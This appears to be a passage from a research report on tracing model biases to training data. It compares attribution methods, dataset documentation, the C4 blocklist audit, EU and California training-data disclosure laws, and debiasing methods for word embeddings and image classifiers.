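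They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For an instruction-tuned language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Much of the fragility that Basu and colleagues found therefore seems to come from crude approximations and noisy retraining, rather than from extrapolating from small changes in the weight given to training examples.

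MAGIC works only if the trained model responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and developers must alter many standard training procedures to achieve this. A new run with a different random start also brings back the second term, unless the developer averages over several runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the compute needed to trace one behaviour close to that of training the model.

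The effect of deleting a random set of documents is also easier to predict than the effect of deleting the sets a developer would want to remove, which consist of similar documents. The guide to *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, describes the usual assumption that the effects of deleting individual documents roughly add up. The earlier example with two 10s showed that this assumption can fail.

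Heo and colleagues measured how much this failure can hurt fine-tuning. For each of seven tasks, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. On school mathematics problems, the top-scoring examples gave 19.4 and the random ones 46.8. Adding their pairwise term, which discounts examples similar to those already chosen, raised the average to 66.9. The individual scores did contain useful information, but selecting only the highest-scoring examples produced too many near-duplicates.

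### Recovering a known source

Agreement with retraining does not show whether the high-scoring text is recognisably related to the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in pretraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every sentence that showed it from the corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. When only the first model got a test item right, it had presumably learned the answer from the removed sentences, so the researchers checked whether those sentences received the highest scores.

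The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. To trace facts, the team trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction) with BM25, a keyword search that ranks text by shared words, giving rare words more weight. Each method ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences.

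Filtering worked better for grammar than for facts. At the two largest training sizes, it lowered accuracy to chance or below on three of the four grammatical rules. Accuracy on facts fell by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 usable facts in the open text and 261 in Wikipedia.

The table gives results for the largest models. The middle column shows how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by the best attribution method came from the removed set. The ranking subtracts each sentence's influence on the wrong answer.

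| Property | Best attribution method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, open text | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Worse |

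K-FAC did best on all four grammatical rules and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. The keyword search found every reflexive sentence, presumably because the word "himself" identifies them. It did poorly on facts partly because of how the test was scored. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France" to search for. Without the subtraction, the keyword search did much better.

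Many of the sentences from outside the removed set were relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Other results were less clearly relevant. When K-FAC traced facts in Wikipedia, 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both things that the fact connects, and 66% named only one. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

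A developer looking for the source of a bias would have no set of removed documents to check against, and could not tell from the score whether an odd-looking document had contributed. The experiment also made attribution easier, because Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that specific, easily filtered sentences were likely to teach. A stereotype spread thinly over a corpus would probably be harder to trace, though their models are small and they trained each only once.

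Yu and colleagues tested a case closer to a stereotype by varying how many training documents taught the same fact. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. The first set of facts described made-up functions that always return the same value. With one document per function, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per function, it recovered fewer than 10%, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the form of the question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to almost nothing. On the second set, invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method recovered more than 32%. The keyword search did well throughout because the invented names and attributes were distinctive.

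The methods did poorly partly because they averaged over whole documents, which diluted the signal from the few tokens that carried the fact. The team switched to the negative log-odds loss described earlier and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Recall then rose by between 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for simple gradient similarity. The new loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts, where removing the documents TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 40%, up from 8% with the previous loss.

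### Attribution against simpler tools

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included a task closer to unwanted behaviour in *DATE-LM*, their benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above the harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best attribution method was LESS, which compares compressed gradients and scored 0.63. WildGuard, a classifier that judges text by its content, scored 0.83. Comparing the model's internal activity on different texts, which needs no gradients, scored 0.99. When the researchers added safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data, WildGuard still scored 0.82, but LESS fell to 0.37 and the comparison of internal activity to 0.59. Both had ranked many of the refusals as unsafe,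 so a developer who deleted the examples they flagged would also remove refusals that teach a model to decline toxic requests.

This test favours classifiers because its labels are based on what a text says, not how it affects the model. An attribution method that found a harmless-looking example with a harmful effect would score lower. Still, not every classifier did well; OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.27. In a separate check, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the models, which made them safer.

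In a test of fact tracing, researchers changed names in the training text, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that matching words was no longer enough to find the supporting documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, gradient similarity ranked 63% of these documents in its top 50, twice as many as keyword search. Comparing the model's internal activity, which takes less computation, also found 63%. On the smaller Pythia-1B, the gradient-based method LESS found 50%, and comparing internal activity found 38%.

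### What each kind of evidence supports

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five claims that a developer may be making by saying that a bias "comes from" certain documents. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed | Attribution scores for a stated change, such as removal | Whether the same data will be useful in a later training decision |
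| This is why they contributed | A reading of the text that weighs rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that a reader sees |
| The pattern predicts new results | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the data will have the expected effect |
| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the fix works elsewhere |
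| This is how the data work inside the model | A separately tested account linking data, internal activity and behaviour | Whether this account identifies the best choice of data |

Most of the benchmark results above support only the first claim, and they support it unevenly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the risk that a developer could choose whichever method gives a convenient answer, since the methods often disagree. The fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found are a reason for caution about the second claim. Someone reading "Buenos Aires, October 23." might invent a theory about datelines, when the fragment probably appeared because of how the method scaled its scores.

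The experiments that removed highly ranked data and retrained the model support the fourth claim. Developers can establish that claim without first establishing the earlier ones, and it may be all they need to correct a bias.

Attribution would still have to pass the test Matlin and colleagues demand, a comparison with simpler methods at equal total compute. Their total includes indexing, scoring, trial deletions and training, plus a limited amount of document reading by people. The simpler methods could use the same resources to train on more text or try different mixtures of it.

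Matlin and colleagues ran no such comparison, but the DATE-LM results show why the amount of computing matters. Jiao and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on text chosen in different ways. Text chosen by gradient similarity gave an average of 50.3 on seven general tests, compared with 49.8 for random text, but took 11 times as much computing. Using a classifier to pick educational text gave an average of 50.6 and took only 7% more computing than using random text.

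Even if a ranking of training documents is accurate, deleting the top ones may not remove the bias. Of the four grammatical rules, the one behind "There are few cars" was the easiest to trace, yet at the larger training sizes, filtering out sentences that used it did little to stop the model from learning it. The filter may have missed some, and the rule is easy to learn from few examples. A gender stereotype could survive in the same way if a developer deleted the 10,000 documents that contributed most but left weaker versions of the same message in the rest of the data. In a case described in a later section, deleting the highest-scoring documents barely reduced toxicity.

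A correction can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose a team finds old hospital novels at the top of its list for the nurse habit, deletes them, and sees the habit weaken. The team might conclude that the hospital setting was responsible, but the novels may have mattered because they were full of female pronouns. If so, the habit may return even if the team removes hospital novels from the next corpus, because romances and family sagas full of female pronouns would remain.

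## Do records of a dataset's origin help to correct a bias?

Unlike data attribution, a written record of a dataset's origin and processing doesn't require the trained model, the training data or much computing. It cannot measure the data's influence on the model, but it can narrow the search for a bias's cause and point to causes that attribution would miss, such as text that a filter removed.

### What dataset creators record

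*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets come with datasheets, like those that electronics manufacturers supply with each component to describe how it performs and what it is for. A dataset's creators would answer more than fifty questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how others should use it.

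The answers in a datasheet help the developers who later choose the data, and also the dataset's creators, who can still change their plans while answering. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process for that reason. They also say that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or proving what a dataset contains, so even a complete datasheet would not link a bias to particular documents.

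Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, record the language variety and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. Dataset nutrition labels give numbers, including how often two variables occur together, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). For a model that represents nurses as women, a count of occupations by gender would be more useful than a paragraph about the corpus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes data cards as documentation for the teams that work with a dataset, and recommends that organisations require a datasheet before registering a training dataset.

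The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, reconstructs records that dataset creators left out. In its first audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licence labels were wrong. A later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that the relative coverage of languages and regions had not improved since 2013.

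The group works mainly on copyright and consent, but its records also show which datasets came from another model. If harmless-looking text carries a trait of the model that generated it, that model's name may be the only clue that the trait is there.

Records can also make it practical to test which data caused a bias. If a fine-tuning set consists of a dozen named datasets, a developer can retrain the model without each one in turn, which takes a dozen training runs instead of one per example. The test would only narrow the cause to a dataset rather than a document, but dropping or replacing that dataset may be enough to correct the bias.

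C4, the web corpus that Chang and colleagues searched, is an example of what answering a datasheet's questions can reveal. Google researchers built it in 2019 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provided some of its first documentation. The table uses that paper's findings to answer four of the datasheet questions.

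| Question | Answer for C4 | Use in tracing a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a sample of something larger, and is the sample representative? | It consists of English pages from the April 2019 crawl, about half of them hosted in the United States | Suggests that American text dominates, but not which pages matter |
| Did the creators clean or filter the data? | Among other steps, they removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words | Points to missing text |
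| Can others get the raw data? | Yes, from Common Crawl | Allows a comparison with and without the filter |
| Does it identify groups of people? | No | None, until somebody estimates the groups |

### What C4's blocklist removed

Google's researchers described the blocklist when they introduced C4, two years before the audit, and anyone could read it. But there was no record of its effect. To measure that, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist. The rebuilt version had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million and 156 billion in C4. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

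The dataset's builders meant to exclude obscene pages. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for ethnic groups. The researchers read samples of the removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. They also used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The gap is large, though the rates are rough for web pages because the dialect model came from research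 on tweets.

Given this finding, Dodge and colleagues recommended a simple correction, which was for builders of web corpora to stop using blocklists.

The audit established that the blocklist caused a gap in the data, but not that it affected a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues did not train models with and without the blocklist to compare how they treated minorities, and no later study appears to have tested exactly that change.

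The closest test involved a different filter. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, with and without the passages that a toxicity classifier had flagged. Filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups or in African American English. This makes it plausible that the blocklist did similar harm, but it does not show how much restoring the blocked text would help. Restoring it would also bring back the obscene pages that the list was meant to remove.

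The audit also traced one bias from a model back to its data. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model trained on C4, tended to favour Jewish people over Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". That gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could respond by changing the mix of news sources, but whether that would change the model's answers is unknown, because the audit showed only that the model favoured the group whose name had a higher share of positive words near it.

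### Searching a corpus for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models, so outsiders can search the text itself instead of relying on a description. Its tool OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers pretraining, midtraining and post-training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in all. It takes a model's answer and returns matching documents within seconds:

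1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and that no longer match contains.
2. Keep the stretches that are longest and have the rarest words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with the keyword search BM25.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's results as the causes of a model's answer. Suppose a model writes "the nurse adjusted her glasses" and OLMoTrace finds that sentence in a novel. The model might well have written it without training on the novel, because thousands of other passages pair nurses with "her". Most of those passages use different words, so the search would not return them.

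Chang and colleagues measured the difference between matching and influence for facts. They trained an already trained model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked how much more probable the correct answer became. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on the passages that TrackStar found raised the probability more. The two criteria agreed more closely for larger models and for models trained on more text.

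Text search therefore works best for habits that consist of particular words. A developer who wants to know why a model overuses a phrase can check whether the phrase is common in the data and, if so, at which training stage. A stereotype can be expressed in many ways, so the developer would have to guess the wordings in advance, as Thaler and colleagues did with their lists of occupations and gendered words.

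### Do people fill in the records and use them?

Most public datasets have little or no documentation. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a documentation page with any text, though these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among those with a page, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

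A full page may still contain little about bias. On the top 100 pages, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. Some entries there were specific enough to act on, such as a warning that fewer than half of the speakers were women in most languages of a speech dataset.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) describes a closer reading of 321 such pages. Only 18% identified who had produced the source data, which is basic information for tracing a bias. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports a similar problem across four repositories, where very few of the datasets it covers had more than half of the recommended information.

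An incorrect record can mislead people trying to correct a bias. Researchers often test fairness methods on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. In *South German Credit Data*, Grömping (2019) found that the dataset's published code table was wrong. One code covers women who are or have been married as well as single men, so nobody can tell the sex of the borrowers with that code. Any study that used the old table to equalise the treatment of men and women therefore put some borrowers in the wrong group.

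Careful documentation also takes time. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets and nutrition labels for German Credit and two other popular datasets, but uses a much shorter format for the rest because the full one was too much work to repeat.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) noted that nobody yet knew whether engineers would use such tools to find and address ethical concerns. In an experiment Boyd published the next year, 23 machine-learning engineers thought aloud while working on a task with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet consulted it and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. The groups were small, and the experiment measured what engineers said, not how a finished model behaved.

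Writing the records may help their creators less than Gebru and colleagues hoped. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions about their own data. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical problems that had motivated those questions, and they often struggled to work out what an outsider would need to know.

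No published study appears to have measured a model's bias before and after its developers documented the data. Researchers could test the effect of documentation by giving several teams the same biased dataset and the same amount of time, giving only half of them a datasheet, and comparing the resulting models. Without such a test, the argument that documentation helps correct bias depends on a plausible series of steps, and only the first, noticing the problem, has experimental support.

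### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to publish some of this information. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers to publish a summary of the training content for each new general-purpose AI model they place on the market there. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022.

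The table compares the requirements in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) with those in the California statute, as published by FindLaw.

| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and of the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume (fewer for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
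| Amount of data | One of three very broad ranges for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, which may be a range |
| Cleaning | Steps relevant to copyright and illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the statute itself |

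The Commission lists non-discrimination among the aims of the training-data summary and expects companies that build on a model to judge the diversity of its training data and take precautions. But providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and the size ranges show very little. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found summaries for eleven models from seven providers before enforcement began. GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's large models, and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, were both in the text range of over 10 trillion tokens.

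Even a good summary would not show where the nurse habit came from. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five early summaries on up to 242 points each. The one for the Swiss model Apertus got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Usefulness meant how well people could use the summary to exercise legal rights, such as copyright. A list of web domains might help an author find out whether a developer scraped a certain site, but it does not show how the site's pages portray nurses. The names of models that generated training data are the most promising detail, since they could help a developer find a bias inherited from an older model.

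The disclosures under AB 2013 are vaguer still. OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's lawyers nevertheless argue that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from.

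They made that argument against Elon Musk's company xAI, which is challenging the law on free-speech and trade-secret grounds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that a judge had refused to suspend the law during the case. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. Enforcement would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

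Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish descriptions of data from access to the data. To check how well a dataset represents a group, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, and neither law gives the public that access. They add that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For example, a developer can compensate for a skewed dataset by giving more weight to under-represented examples during training.

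C4's blocklist shows how much these summaries could leave out. Under AB 2013, a developer might only need to say that it removed pages with offensive words. The list might not appear in the EU summary at all, because most of the words on it are legal.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that developers should also have to explain why they made such choices. In this case the explanation would have been a warning, because Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, had compiled the word list to keep bad words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Suppressing a suggestion does little harm, but C4's builders used the same list to discard whole pages.

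## Does removing traced examples beat standard debiasing in classifiers and word embeddings?

Small image classifiers and word embeddings offer the clearest test of whether tracing helps, because they take so little compute that researchers can retrain them many times. Researchers also often know the biased feature, since they picked or built the dataset to contain it, so they can measure how much each correction reduces the bias. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2024, which makes them old by this field's standards. Later work has refined the tracing or looked for simpler substitutes.

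### Deleting articles from a word embedding

A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. GloVe, an embedding method from 2014, learns the vectors from how often words occur near each other.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced the association of science with men and the arts with women. They measured it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For any word *c*, let *g*(*c*) be its average similarity to eight male words minus its average similarity to eight female words. Then:

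WEAT = (mean *g* of science words − mean *g* of arts words) / standard deviation of *g* over both sets

A score of 0 means no association, and a positive score means that science is associated more with men than with women. In embeddings trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, the score was 1.14.

Deleting an article subtracts its word counts from the total. To predict how this changes the word vectors, the team used an influence function and held everything in GloVe fixed except the main word vectors. Each vector then depends only on its own row of counts, so the Hessian splits into one small block per word. For each article, the team had to update only the vectors of the test words it contains.

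They checked the predictions by deleting sets of articles and training five new embeddings on what remained. They did this for the newspaper and Simple English Wikipedia, using both the science test and a harmless one about musical instruments and weapons. The squared correlation between predicted and measured scores was at least 0.985 in every case, though the predictions understated the change when the association reversed. Of the 40 sets chosen by influence, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

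Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the newspaper corpus, also reduced bias in word2vec, a different embedding method. Word2vec's bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11, and its performance on an analogy test did not change significantly.

Brunet and colleagues also tried a simpler method of choosing articles, which compares how often words appear together to how often they would by chance. The table shows how much the science score changed after they removed the Wikipedia articles chosen by each method.

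| Articles removed | Chosen by word counts | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the association reversed. Influence is clearly better than counting words at finding a few articles that contribute to the bias. But 300 articles were only 1% of this corpus, and a developer who could spare that many would remove two thirds of the measured bias by counting words to choose which to delete. Deleting the 300 articles with the highest influence would leave a bias almost as strong as the original, in the opposite direction.

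The WEAT score is easy to manipulate because it averages over only eight words per set, and a rare word's vector depends on so few articles that deleting them moves it a long way. Many of the most influential newspaper articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. This helps explain how removing 0.07% of the articles could reverse the newspaper's score. Some of the fall may reflect a few unstable vectors rather than a broad change in how the embedding represents women and science. A second measure, which places words on an axis from male to female, moved in the expected direction, but it used the same words.

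### Tracing against projection

The standard correction for word embeddings needs no training text. A developer estimates a "gender direction" from a few gendered words, then takes the vectors of all words that should be neutral and removes each vector's component along that direction. If *d* is the unit vector in that direction, a word's vector *w* becomes *w* − (*w*·*d*)*d*.

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, compared this projection with fine-tuning on traced sentences. They trained some word2vec embeddings on Wikipedia sentences with a biased point of view, and others on neutral rewrites of the same sentences. They ranked the sentences by their influence on WEAT scores, then trained further on those that reduced the bias, reversed the training steps for those that increased it, or did both. The table gives the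 scores, where 0 is unbiased.

| Text and test | Original | Projection | Traced sentences | Projection, then traced sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased text: gender and career | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| Biased text: gender and maths | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Biased text: gender and arts | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Biased text: race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
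| Neutral text: gender and career | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Neutral text: gender and maths | 0.66 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Neutral text: gender and arts | −0.82 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Neutral text: race and pleasantness | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

The two corrections worked about equally well for gender in the biased text. Projection failed on race, which Silva and colleagues attribute to the very short list of racial words used to estimate the direction. Projection also created a career bias in the neutral text, where there had been almost none.

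Yet the traced correction mostly did not act on the source of the bias. In six of the eight cases, Silva and colleagues used only sentences that lowered the score, between 5 and 100 of them, and reversed none of the sentences that raised it. One sentence that lowered the maths score was about a programming language's appeal to female students. A developer might use a word search to find sentences that offset the bias equally well, or write them. Silva and colleagues tested neither option, and they used the same score to choose the sentences and to judge the result. Training for 1,000 updates instead of 10 to 100 could also push the career bias well past zero.

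Tracing revealed a source of bias that a word search would probably miss. Two of the most influential sentences for the race test defined Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, and contained none of the test's names or pleasant words. But the embedding placed African American names closer to religious terms than it placed European American names, so sentences that linked religion with hatred affected the score indirectly.

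### Classifiers that use the wrong feature

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the right answer and a feature that should not decide it. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. A classifier can therefore label most images correctly by using the background instead of the bird.

Overall accuracy hides this problem, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The numbers in this example are invented:

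| Group | Test photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 937 | 93.7% |

The worst-group accuracy is 58%, even though the model gets almost 94% of the photographs right.

The usual corrections require a developer to know that the background is the problem, but not which photographs caused the model to rely on it. One is group balancing, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three forms of it: deleting examples from large groups, sampling small groups more often, and giving small groups more weight in the loss. Group DRO, a related method, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

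Last-layer retraining needs even fewer resources. The developer trains the network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small balanced set. This can work because the network has usually learned to detect both birds and backgrounds, and the final layer determines how much each affects the prediction. *DDB* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that this is enough to make a classifier perform well across groups.

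### Deleting the examples that hurt the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues tested tracing against all these methods. Their paper, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), starts from a training set without group labels and a small validation set that has them. D3M then takes four steps:

1. **Score.** Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example *i* raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example.
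2. **Average by group.** Let τ(*g*)ᵢ be example *i*'s average score over the validation examples in group *g*.
3. **Weight the groups.** Let ℓ_g be the model's loss on group *g*, and calculate *A*ᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(*g*)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g), with both sums over the groups. Groups with a higher loss count more.
4. **Delete and retrain.** Remove every training example whose *A*ᵢ is negative, and train a new model on the rest.

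Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2. Their weights are then about 0.69 and 0.31. A photograph that scores −2 for the first group and +3 for the second has *A* = 0.69 × (−2) + 0.31 × 3 = −0.45. D3M deletes the photograph, although it helps the second group more than it hurts the first.

The team used four tasks. One was Waterbirds, and two others used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In the first CelebA task, the model judged whether a person was young or old, and young women and old men were over-represented. In the second, it judged whether a person was blond, and 94% of the blond people were women. In the fourth task, MultiNLI, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" are common when the two sentences contradict each other.

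The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Validation" means a method needed group labels only for the validation set, and "all" means it needed them for the training set too.

| Method | Group labels | Age | Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| Automatic D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
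| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| Balancing by sampling | All | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| Balancing by deletion | All | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 | 77.5 |
| Group DRO | All | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 78.9 |

D3M matched or beat both forms of balancing on every task while using fewer labels. The training set for the age task had 40,000 photographs from over-represented groups and 10,000 from the others, so balancing by deletion had to discard 30,000. D3M needed to delete only about 10,000, and deleting photographs at random didn't achieve the same improvement.

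The advantage over last-layer retraining is much smaller, averaging 1.6 percentage points, and last-layer retraining did better on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues point out that this dataset favours last-layer retraining because its validation set has 133 examples of the worst group and its training set has only 56.

Differences of a few points may also come from how carefully each team tuned the methods. With the same network design, Group DRO scored 90.6% on the blond task here but 84.4% in the comparison that accompanied Fast Model Debiasing, another correction method.

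The deleted photographs shared some recognisable features. On the age task, the most harmful categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these photographs were mislabelled. The researchers then deleted all the photographs in the five worst categories, selecting them by these descriptions instead of by their individual scores. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, about 60% of the improvement that D3M had achieved.

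Automatic D3M needs no group labels. It looks for validation examples that depend on unusual training data and treats them as a group. On ImageNet, where nobody had labelled the biases in advance, it separated photographs of cooked and uncooked cauliflower, for example. Worst-group accuracy for cauliflower rose from 63.6% to 79.4%, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell by about 0.2 points. On MultiNLI, though, the researchers inspected the candidate groupings themselves and chose the one that separated sentences with and without negation.

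### Tracing a bias and correcting it with other data

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a bias can be corrected with data other than the data that caused it. The method measures how much a prediction changes when only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes. It then uses an influence function to rank the training examples by how much they contribute to that difference.

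The team compared three versions of this approach on handwritten digits whose colours were a misleading clue. The first reverses the influence of the most harmful training examples. The second replaces their influence with that of similar digits in a different colour. The third makes the same kind of adjustment using a small outside set of matched pairs instead of the training examples.

| Correction | Accuracy | Remaining bias | Time |
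|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 0.374 | – |
| Reverse harmful training examples | 90.7% | 0.118 | 36.9 seconds |
| Replace them with counterparts | 91.2% | 0.102 | 39.6 seconds |
| Use outside pairs | 90.4% | 0.105 | 0.06 seconds |

Tracing added less than one percentage point of accuracy over using pairs from outside the training data and took more than 600 times as long, so Chen and colleagues used outside pairs in their main experiments. In CelebA, they matched photographs of people with the same hair colour but different genders, and adjusted only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on the blond task rose from 47.4% to 87.2% in about three minutes, while overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. The pairs came from the test set, so they may have suited the test unusually well. This correction required knowing that gender was the misleading attribute, but not which training examples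 caused the bias.

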